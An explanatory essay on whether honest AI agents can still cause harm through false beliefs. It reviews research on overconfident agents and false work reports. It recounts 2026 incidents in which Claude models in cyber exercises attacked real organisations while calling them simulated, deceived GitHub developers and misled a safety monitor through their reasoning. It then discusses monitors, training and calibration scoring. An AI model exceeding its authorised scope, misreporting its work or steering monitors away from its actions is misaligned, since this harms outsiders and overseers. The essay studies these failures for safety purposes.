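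In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 was waiting for a training program that had crashed. The program's log file had stopped growing at 12:57 p.m., and over the next eight hours the agent checked it at least six times and saw the same size and timestamp. It noticed that the timestamp was stuck, but it also saw that memory use had risen and suggested that the program might be buffering its output. Like the suspicious referee, the agent had the evidence but explained it away. If the engineer had asked how the training was going, the agent could have sincerely told her that it was still running. Garikaparthi and colleagues selected such episodes to illustrate failures, so we can't infer from them how common these failures are.

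### Are newer and larger models better?

Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models are better at judging their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although the Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task.

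*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) gives the reply more support. It compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, with two small models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. On an easier set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance of success by 13 percentage points, compared with 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. GLM-5.2 was also better at picking a successful attempt out of 32. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged that 31 of its 32 attempts had succeeded when only one had. On another, both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

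These gaps somewhat understate the stronger model's overconfidence, because a model that nearly always succeeds has little room to be overconfident. We can allow for this by comparing each model's predicted failure rate with its actual one. GLM-5.2 predicted that it would fail about 14% of the time and failed 27% of the time. Tmax-9B predicted about 23% and failed 45% of the time. Both models therefore predicted about half as many failures as they had, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted about a third as many as it had. The strongest model made fewer mistakes, as the reply would lead us to expect, but it was no better than Tmax-9B at predicting how many it would make.

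More recent models still make false reports about their own work. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a test in which coding agents had to build or improve other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. As with the estimates of success, the errors were overoptimistic. All nine of the unsupported reports in these two parts of the test claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record.

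In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models, eight of them leading commercial ones, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had. Since the agents' own records contradicted these reports, some of the agents may have been lying. Others may have lost track of what they had read, which would make their claims honest mistakes about their own actions. We can't determine from these figures how many were lying and how many were mistaken.

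One case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) looks more like an honest mistake. The agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes, which help the database find records quickly. Two tests passed, and the agent announced that all its tasks were complete. But when a table already had the new type of key, the agent's code stopped before it reached the indexes, and neither test covered a table that had the new key but lacked the indexes. The agent drew the wrong conclusion from passing tests, much as ours did from the word "finished". Overstated success made up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study.

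### Is a stated confidence a belief?

So far we have assumed that an agent's stated estimate of success is what it believes. If agents expect to fail but give a high estimate because it sounds better, they are being dishonest, and work on honesty would help after all.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents were overconfident under three different ways of asking, and suggests that an agent committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. The paper concludes that the agents' stated confidence can help rank cases from more to less promising, but should not be read as a probability without correction. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the internal activity of three fairly small models better than methods that look only at the models' outputs. The models may therefore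 contain information about their chances of success that they don't express, though this doesn't show that they believe it.

But commitment can't explain all of the overconfidence. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the assessor had not written the solution it was judging and had no earlier decision to defend. The researchers also had GPT and Gemini judge each other's work. GPT judged its own solutions more leniently, but Gemini was more lenient with GPT's, and both were overconfident in every combination.

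Barkan and colleagues provide better evidence that the estimates are sincere. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimated chances of success, and turned out badly because the estimates were too optimistic. On our working definition, an agent believes what it consistently states and acts on, so these models seem to have believed their estimates. Kaddour and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Claude's average estimate for the same solutions was 61% or 47%, depending on whether the instructions told it to look for bugs, and it isn't clear which figure, if either, was its belief. Some of the overconfidence is probably a matter of presentation and some is real error, but nobody has yet established how much of it is each.

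An agent's success rate also doesn't show how safe it is. Most failed software repairs hurt nobody, because a test catches them, and an agent can complete a task perfectly while leaking a customer's data. An agent that overrates its programming ability could still be good at spotting dangers, particularly if its developer has trained it to be cautious about them. OpenSkillRisk comes closest to measuring this directly. The wide gap it found between the best and worst systems suggests that better models could help a lot, but even the best system failed to give a useful warning for one danger in five.

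### Harder tasks for better agents

The reply is strongest when the task stays the same. A better agent will make fewer mistakes in copying a particular database, and if the engineer's company used the agent only for that, honest mistakes would probably become rare. But companies usually give better agents longer and harder jobs.

Suppose a job has 50 steps and an agent has an independent 1% chance of forming a false belief at each step. Its chance of finishing the job without a false belief is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A new version of the agent makes half as many errors per step, so the company gives it jobs of 100 steps. The chance is now 0.995^100, again about 61%. If the company gives it jobs of 150 steps instead, the chance falls to 47%, and the new agent is more likely than the old one to end up with a false belief, even though it is more accurate at each step.

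Kaddour and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, that the length of task agents can complete doubled every seven months over six years. METR has since reported faster growth. It usually measures the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. If people kept lengthening tasks to match that limit, agents would still fail half of them, however capable they became.

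Whether this matters for honest reports depends on whether agents notice when a task is becoming too hard for them. Suvarna and colleagues' results suggest that agents notice but don't lower their expectations enough. When the researchers gave their three models harder tasks, all three lowered their forecasts, but their actual success fell further, and each model's overconfidence grew by two or three points. The change is small, and the same models took both tests, so the results don't show what would happen if capability and difficulty rose together. Developers might be able to train agents to predict their own failures, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets out to do.

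A company could avoid the problem by keeping a more capable agent on the jobs its predecessor did, but it would give up much of what it paid for, and its competitors might not do the same. More often, a company will respond to an agent's good record by giving it more authority as well as harder work. An engineer who would once have let the agent copy one table may now let it move a whole data centre, where acting on a false belief can destroy far more and she is less likely to notice that the belief is false. The harm from honest mistakes could then grow even while the agent makes fewer of them.

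## What happened when AI models said the real internet was a simulation?

In 2026, Anthropic gave four of its Claude models capture-the-flag exercises that ran for between 10 and 34 hours. Each model had to break into the computers of a made-up company and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact, it could reach the internet, because Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other and left a connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in seven runs, the models found the connection and broke into the systems of real organisations.

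| Model | What it did | What it took its targets to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's data | machines set up for the exercise | it used up its budget of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | downloaded and altered a real company's user records | a real company that was part of the exercise | the company's system stopped responding |
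| an unreleased research model | broke into one unrelated organisation's systems | other contestants' targets on a replica of the internet | it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | parts of a simulated internet | the session timed out |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

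If the models sincerely believed that their targets were part of an exercise, they were honest agents that did harm because of a false belief, which fits the argument. But it is hard to establish what they believed, and Anthropic changed its mind about this within six weeks.

### From a mistaken belief to biased reasoning

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on July 30, before it had found the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic said the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. They had been told there was no internet access, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so a target that looked real was not clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend.

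The July account already contained some evidence against this view. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing its package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

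On September 9, Anthropic changed its diagnosis, now attributing the attacks to two faults in the models. These were *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively to favour what it is already inclined to do, and *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. As thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says that the company had meanwhile written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later walked this back.

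For its second assessment, Anthropic looked beyond the models' unprompted statements for evidence of what they believed. It paused copies of each run at various points and asked the model about its situation. It also edited the record just before a decision, let the model continue from there many times, and counted how often the model still attacked. In addition, it used experimental tools that turn a model's internal activity into words. Other AI models did much of the classifying, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

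All of this is a company's evidence about its own products. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and to staff. METR had apparently published no findings from it by early November 2026. Two other METR publications from that autumn could be mistaken for its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written in August. The other publication concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and is separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

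### Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 was able to recognise evidence of the real internet. Anthropic took the results that the model had received from other systems during its run and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without anything that had come before. The copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model's reasoning text clearly labelled such evidence as real in only three cases. It described 72% of the results as belonging to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%. (Anthropic gives the three cases as 1% of all actions. But the run had about 1,880 actions, and three of those would be less than 0.2%, so the percentages presumably refer to a smaller set.)

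Mythos 5 was one of the most capable models in existence, and it could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. It still stated a false belief during the task, which weakens the argument that capable agents will have accurate beliefs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model in the run, which had been told that it had no internet access, evidence that the copies presumably hadn't seen. Suppose that, because of this instruction, the model starts with only a 1% probability that it has reached the real internet. It then sees something twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule the probability rises to about 2%, so the model is right to go on thinking that it is in a simulation. But after ten such observations, if they are independent, the probability is about 91%. A model that weighs each new observation against its original assumption,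 without combining the observations, will find the simulation more likely every time.

Realistic details aren't independent evidence that an environment is real, because someone who simulated one website convincingly may have simulated others. Still, Mythos 5 encountered payment pages, telephone services and email providers, and few exercises would include all of these. It never systematically tested whether they were real. When security scanners downloaded its package, it took them for scripted actors. In five places it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, although none of these steps was itself harmful.

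The model became less willing to admit that its actions might affect real systems between deciding to publish the package and publishing it. Shortly after the decision, copies of the model admitted this in up to 88% of their answers to questions. By about action 250, the figure had fallen to around 15%. It dropped almost to zero after the software around the model condensed the model's earlier work into a summary, and it was still near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. A second summary brought the figure back up to about 40%.

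Anthropic then edited the record to see what would change the model's behaviour. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. In one run it said it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and proceeded anyway. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when the record included a line explicitly stating that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

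The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that continuing to act made the model more likely to keep going, and this tendency may also have affected how it interpreted new evidence.

### Did Mythos 5 believe what it said?

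When Anthropic told copies of the model that their answers were private notes no operator would read, the share that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. A sincere speaker's answer shouldn't depend on who will read it, so the increase suggests that the model sometimes held back a concern. The effect isn't large, though, and most copies gave the same reassuring answer in private.

The model also contradicted itself. One copy put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. The model backed away from its earlier answer in this way in 56% of such exchanges, and stopped or reduced what it was doing in 7%. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what the model believes, but it found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being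 misleading.

Even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed the 5% figure, it should have stopped. By the calculation the engineer would use before deleting her database, a 5% chance of doing damage is acceptable only if success is worth at least a nineteenth of that damage. Mythos 5 stood to gain only the solution to a test exercise, and it risked attacking strangers. Its recklessness is therefore a separate fault from its false belief, and correcting the belief from 1% to 5% would not have been enough.

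The evidence from inside the model is weak. It comes from a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short written explanations. The model's reasoning text described the environment as simulated for 234 actions, and for 44 of those, the tool's explanation indicated something real. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout, the explanation described a real payment page having loaded. But the tool can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own.

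A separate incident in Britain provides some outside evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model reasoned that it was probably in 2026 after all and that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was probably real. It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test, which allowed it to continue.

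In the British investigation, telling the model the facts clearly didn't always stop it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model continued even when told that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It often acknowledged the risk of harm and went ahead. The single plain line in Anthropic's experiment had worked much better, but given AISI's finding, we can't assume that an accurate belief would have stopped Mythos 5 in general.

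### The research model tested its belief and got it wrong

The unreleased research model, which Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its task as intended until the exercise shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, it reached the internet. It then reasoned at length about whether the internet was real and ran experiments to find out.

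Some of the evidence was mixed. The model received genuine security certificates, but some replies came back implausibly fast and a well-known public store of files was missing. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. When Anthropic showed the individual pieces of evidence to a separate copy of the model, the copy judged that 66% of them pointed to the real internet. The model in the run had judged that 31% pointed to the real internet and 38% to a simulation. These figures cover only the period when the model was debating the question, so they aren't directly comparable with the 79% and 1% for Mythos 5.

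The model repeated its mistake in 75% of replays, again concluding that the real internet was a simulation. It accepted evidence of a simulation at face value but required near-certain evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic confronted it with this double standard, the model always conceded some bias, and in 28% of its answers it also decided that the internet was real.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model acted on what it believed. When the experimenters showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it read the evidence correctly and left the real targets alone. It then always looked for other targets that might be simulated, in effect searching for a plan it could believe was safe. When Anthropic gave it a legitimate way to abandon the task, it quit every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

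In the actual incident, the model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from this and cautiously noted that it fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding better. The September experiments made the model's decision to stop look like luck. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from the same point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases. It might still have stopped eventually if each further step gave it a fresh chance to do so, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether this was the case.

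### Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real

Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target without success. It then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, wrote in its reasoning that this was a real website with real users, and attacked it. When asked at various points whether the company really existed, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there.

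Its false belief was therefore about permission. It assumed that a company with the right name that it could reach from the exercise must be part of the exercise, and it questioned this in only 1.5% of replays. The model never asked itself who exactly had given permission to attack a real company's live system, though it could have corrected its mistake by doing so. When Anthropic asked, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

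Adding a record showing that the company had been in business for years made no difference, as we would expect if Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of runs in which the model accessed the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those remaining runs it only looked at data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have given some weight to whether it was authorised, but not enough to check.

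When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations of what the system was, the model gave 47% on average to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise, in which case the model was stealing from an outsider.

Anthropic has studied the fourth incident less closely. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. It never called its surroundings a simulation, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and in 1% it wondered whether they belonged to someone else.

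### The shipowner who believed his ship was safe

William Kingdon Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, described a person in a similar position in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that it is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and people have told him it may not be seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders as ungenerous. He comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe. It sinks with everyone on board, and he collects the insurance.

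Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths. The man's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He had formed his belief by stifling his doubts rather than investigating.

If one of the emigrants had asked the shipowner whether the ship was safe, he would have honestly said yes. That would have been an honest mistake by the definition used so far, but Clifford shows that a person can still be to blame for such a mistake, even though the everyday phrase suggests that nobody is. The emigrants would have needed to know how the shipowner came by his belief, which even a perfect lie detector would not have revealed.

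Clifford's complaint contains a test of whether the shipowner would have believed something else if the ship had been in a different state. He would not have, because the cost of the overhaul settled his belief. This test doesn't depend on blame, so it can be used even if Clifford's moral language may seem odd when applied to a language model, and even if, as some philosophers argue, we can't choose our beliefs at all. Anthropic could run the test on its models directly by changing the evidence and watching what happened.

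The research model resembles the shipowner, except that it investigated and he never did. Evidence could change its mind, but it accepted poor reasons to carry on because it wanted to finish the task. Mythos 5 fits the comparison less well. Stronger evidence changed what it said about the internet but hardly changed what it did, as if the shipowner had admitted that the ship might sink and still sent it to sea.

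Clifford then changes the story so that the ship is sound and arrives safely. He holds the owner just as guilty, because the owner had the same bad grounds for his belief and was only lucky. The same reasoning applies to later tests in which Anthropic recreated the incidents inside an actual simulation. A model that attacks because it has decided that nothing is real is right in these tests, but it may have used reasoning that would give the wrong answer elsewhere. But if the simulation has obvious flaws, the model may have good grounds for its belief.

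### The monitor that Mythos 5 persuaded

Nobody was reading the models' reasoning as they worked. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors, AI systems that check other models' actions, would have raised an alarm. One monitor reviews records afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the records included the model's reasoning text. When Anthropic removed that text and left the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's explanation that everything was simulated had led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

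The monitor would have done better without the report, because the actions themselves looked suspicious. As with the engineer who reads "The backup is complete", it made no difference whether the report was sincere.

Removing the reasoning does not always work, however. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. Reading a model's account helped the monitor only when the account was accurate, and otherwise misled it.

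Other safeguards would have worked better. New monitors that can halt a run in progress reliably caught the behaviour in all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A filter from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during the attacks, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

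### Can training produce convenient beliefs?

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that when animals are good at spotting deception, those that try to deceive them will evolve to deceive themselves too, because a deceiver who believes his own story doesn't give himself away. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea on people in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants did a difficult task, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. In private, this half rated their own performance more highly than the rest did. The researchers also artificially raised some participants' confidence, which made them more persuasive.

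Something similar could happen to an AI model in training, a risk that *Truthful AI* calls strategic delusion. For example, a model might earn 10 points for finishing a task by forbidden means. If it admits what it did, it loses 8 points and keeps 2. If it lies, and a detector catches half of all lies and takes away 8 points for each one caught, it keeps 6 on average. If it sincerely believes that the rule doesn't apply, it has nothing to admit and there is no lie to detect. Even if this false belief loses it 2 points on other tasks, it keeps 8, more than it would by admitting or lying. Improving the detector until it catches nine lies in ten lowers the average for lying to 2.8, but the false belief still earns 8. A reward of more than 8 points for stopping instead of using the forbidden means would change the outcome.

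This is a conjecture with made-up numbers, and experiments support only parts of it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning text revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. This shows that penalising admissions can remove them, but as far as anyone can tell, the model was hiding its intentions rather than deceiving itself.

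*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), by Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll, comes closer to showing self-deception. They trained models to behave in a certain way and then gave them instructions that forbade it. The models produced plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and played down the harm. Small models judging this reasoning missed some of it, and it occasionally persuaded them, much as Mythos 5 persuaded the monitor. But the models may not have believed their written justifications, so this study doesn't show that training creates sincere false beliefs either.

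Anthropic looked for the source of the problem in its own training and didn't find a single root cause. About 2 to 4% of the training episodes of recent models contained mild forms of biased reasoning. The most common form was the thought that the tests wouldn't check something, while "this isn't real" made up only 0.5% of the flagged episodes. The rates did not rise during training, and for Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4% to 2.0%, which counts against the idea that training was steadily rewarding the habit. However, the classifier looked for cases in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it, so it would have missed a model that had learned not to notice the rule.

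Another possible explanation involves no motive. Much of Claude's training takes place on mock websites and in simulated offices, where the thought "this is only a simulation" is correct. Anthropic suggests that models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. That would be a bad habit of extrapolation, like that of the agent that had made forty backups on quiet Sunday nights, rather than a motivated belief like the shipowner's. This can't fully explain the behaviour, because the models did recognise real systems when they saw the evidence alone, but perhaps the setting of an exercise triggers the habit.

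Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces biased reasoning. It trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, which corresponds to raising the reward for stopping in the example above. It released a version trained without these tasks because employees found it more usable and tests showed only a small difference in behaviour, but it now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

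Newer models behave better in tests. In recreated capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that the environment was a simulation. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

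But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave well because it expects to be graded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models improved because of their training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If they improved because they knew, they still have not learned to tell a simulation from the real world, and confusing the two now happens to make them careful.

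### Which of these were honest mistakes?

All four models began with an honest and blameless mistake. The people in charge had told them they had no internet access, and at first they had no reason to doubt it. The research model's later belief that it was on a replica internet was probably an honest mistake too. It tested whether the internet was real, gave consistent answers except while it was debating the question, and left targets alone when they were clearly real. Its reasoning was biased, so this mistake was not blameless, but training it never to lie would not have prevented the attack. The early Opus 4.6's later mistake may also have been honest, although the evidence is weaker.

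Opus 4.7's attack is better described as reckless than as a lie or an honest mistake about what was real. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a real company. Its belief that it had permission was false but seems to have been sincere. However, it abandoned that belief as soon as anyone asked where the permission came from, and it had never ruled out that the company was an unrelated third party. Its honest reasoning could have limited the harm if somebody had been reading it. Anthropic's after-the-event monitor would have flagged about half of its actions during the attack.

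In the British incident, Mythos 5 appears to have lied outright. iTnews reports that when a GitHub user pointed out that the code it had submitted was malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing, replaced the code with a new malicious version, and publicly claimed to have corrected an accident. It knew this claim was untrue, even if it believed the developers were characters in a game.

The present evidence doesn't show whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed its repeated statement that it was in a simulation or used it as an excuse. A sincere but biased believer would have written the same reasoning as a model that had found a useful excuse. Its answers in private and its contradictions suggest an excuse, but a plain statement mostly stopped it in Anthropic's experiment, which suggests that the belief had some effect on its behavior. Early in the run, its answers were too inconsistent to meet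 the working definition of belief, either that the internet was real or that it was simulated. By the time it published the package, it was telling nearly everyone who asked that nothing was real, and it may have believed it.

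## What makes an honest agent safer to rely on when it may be wrong?

An engineer whose agent is honest but sometimes wrong is still better off than one whose agent lies. If she asks an honest agent why it believes something, it gives her its real reasons, and she can check them.

### What honesty still provides

Suppose she asks the agent with the database whether she can delete the old copy, and it answers, "Yes, it is safe." That answer gives her nothing to check, so she asks how it knows. "The copying program printed 'finished' and reported no errors," the agent replies. She asks whether it compared the tables. "No, I assumed the program would report any table it couldn't copy." She tells it that the program skips tables in use without reporting them. "Then I don't know whether the backup is complete," the agent says. "Please keep the old database until I have counted the tables."

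The agent's first answer and its reason came from the same false belief, but she could spot the error only from the reason. A dishonest agent that wanted the database deleted might have falsely claimed to have compared the tables, and asking would have left her worse off.

The agent's last reply required more than honesty, because an agent can honestly tell a developer that she hasn't changed its mind. In Anthropic's experiments, the research model left real targets alone once the evidence was unambiguous, while Mythos 5 often carried on. A developer therefore needs separate evidence that an agent accepts correction, though she will at least find out if an honest agent is stubborn.

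The conversation helped because the engineer knew something the agent didn't. If she had never heard that the program skips tables, "finished" would have sounded like a good reason to her too, and she might have deleted the database with more confidence than before. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor in a similar way. When the agent knows more than she does, she may learn more by asking what it hasn't checked, because she doesn't need to understand the copying program to see that nobody has looked at the new server.

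An honest agent's mistakes are also easier for an overseer to catch, because the agent doesn't hide them where she isn't looking. Suppose an agent takes ten harmful actions and she has time to inspect half of everything it does. If the agent is honest and its mistakes are unrelated to what she inspects, she catches about five. A deceptive agent that knows her habits can put all ten in the half she won't inspect, so she catches none.

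*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety argument on a similar difference. It develops the Scientist AI proposal, in which a system that only makes predictions screens the actions of other systems. The predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so the paper argues that it is unlikely to learn to underestimate danger in a coordinated way. Suppose a harmful plan has five steps and the predictor has a 20% chance of missing the danger in each. If the misses are independent, it would approve the whole plan about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), whereas a system whose goal was for the plan to succeed could approve all five steps.

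The argument covers harms that need many such errors, or very large ones. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and one such mistake can lead an agent to delete a database. Honest mistakes can also occur together without intent. If all five steps look safe because of one false assumption, the plan gets through 20% of the time.

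Their design would also let her question the system's reasons more precisely. The system could return its answer with the statements it relied on and a probability for each, such as 97% for "a program that prints 'finished' has copied every table". She could then see which assumption to check first. The probabilities feed into the answer, so training penalises reasons that don't support the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues concede that the system might have beliefs it can't put into words, and they set out requirements for such a system but haven't built one.

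### Rewarding an agent for its real probability

These probabilities help only if the agent reports them honestly and they are reasonably accurate. Simply asking for them doesn't work well. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, agents running on GPT-5.1 overstated their chance of success by 24 to 66 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and how they were asked.

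A developer can instead train the agent with a scoring rule that makes honesty its best policy. The best known is the *Brier score*. Let c be the stated probability that the backup is complete, and let Y be 1 if it is complete and 0 if it isn't. The agent's reward is

1 − (c − Y)².

Suppose the agent believes that there is a 70% chance. Its expected reward is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79 if it says 70%;

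0.7 × (1 − 0.01²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.71 if it says 99%.

More generally, if p is the agent's real probability, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. Rules with this property are called *strictly proper*. Some other sensible-looking rules, such as a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, don't have it. Under that rule, the same agent would expect 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so it would do best to claim certainty.

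A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for honestly reporting its probability, but that probability may still be based on poor information. An agent that is 97% sure that the backup is complete, because it misunderstands the word "finished", maximises its expected reward by saying 97%. Training can lower that figure only if somebody counts the tables and records that the backup was incomplete. An evaluator who also took "finished" as proof would reward the agent for being sure.

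Even a perfectly calibrated agent can tell the engineer almost nothing. If it succeeds at 20% of its tasks and always gives a 20% chance of success, its average reward is 0.84, but she can't tell which tasks to check. An agent that knew each outcome in advance would get an average reward of 1. So the rule rewards better information but gives the agent no way to get it.

The Brier score also gives an agent little incentive to estimate rare dangers accurately. In the earlier example, the engineer took a losing action because the agent put a 5% risk at 0.5%. That error would lower the agent's average reward by only (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002. A logarithmic rule, which is also proper but penalizes confident errors more heavily, would lower it by about 0.010 on one version of a 0-to-1 scale. A developer worried about such errors would probably have to give them extra weight.

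### Training an agent to predict its own failures

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, Ashutosh Hathidara used rewards based on the Brier score to train an agent that does household tasks in a text-based game. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. At every step, it chose an action and stated, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed, which is harder to judge than the latest move. In each of 120 training rounds, it tried four tasks six times each, and the reward depended on how closely each stated confidence matched the attempt's outcome.

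Hathidara then tested four versions of the training on 128 new tasks. The agent still succeeded in about 20% of attempts, but its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. About 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, which it could have expressed by giving the same low number every time.

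Other figures show that the agent learned a little more than that. Of the most confident tenth of its statements in the first three steps, 49% came from successful attempts before training and 56 to 66% did afterwards. Given one early step from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt, the agent was more confident about the step from the successful attempt 69% of the time before training and 74 to 79% afterwards. A control agent, rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for being right, reached 71%.

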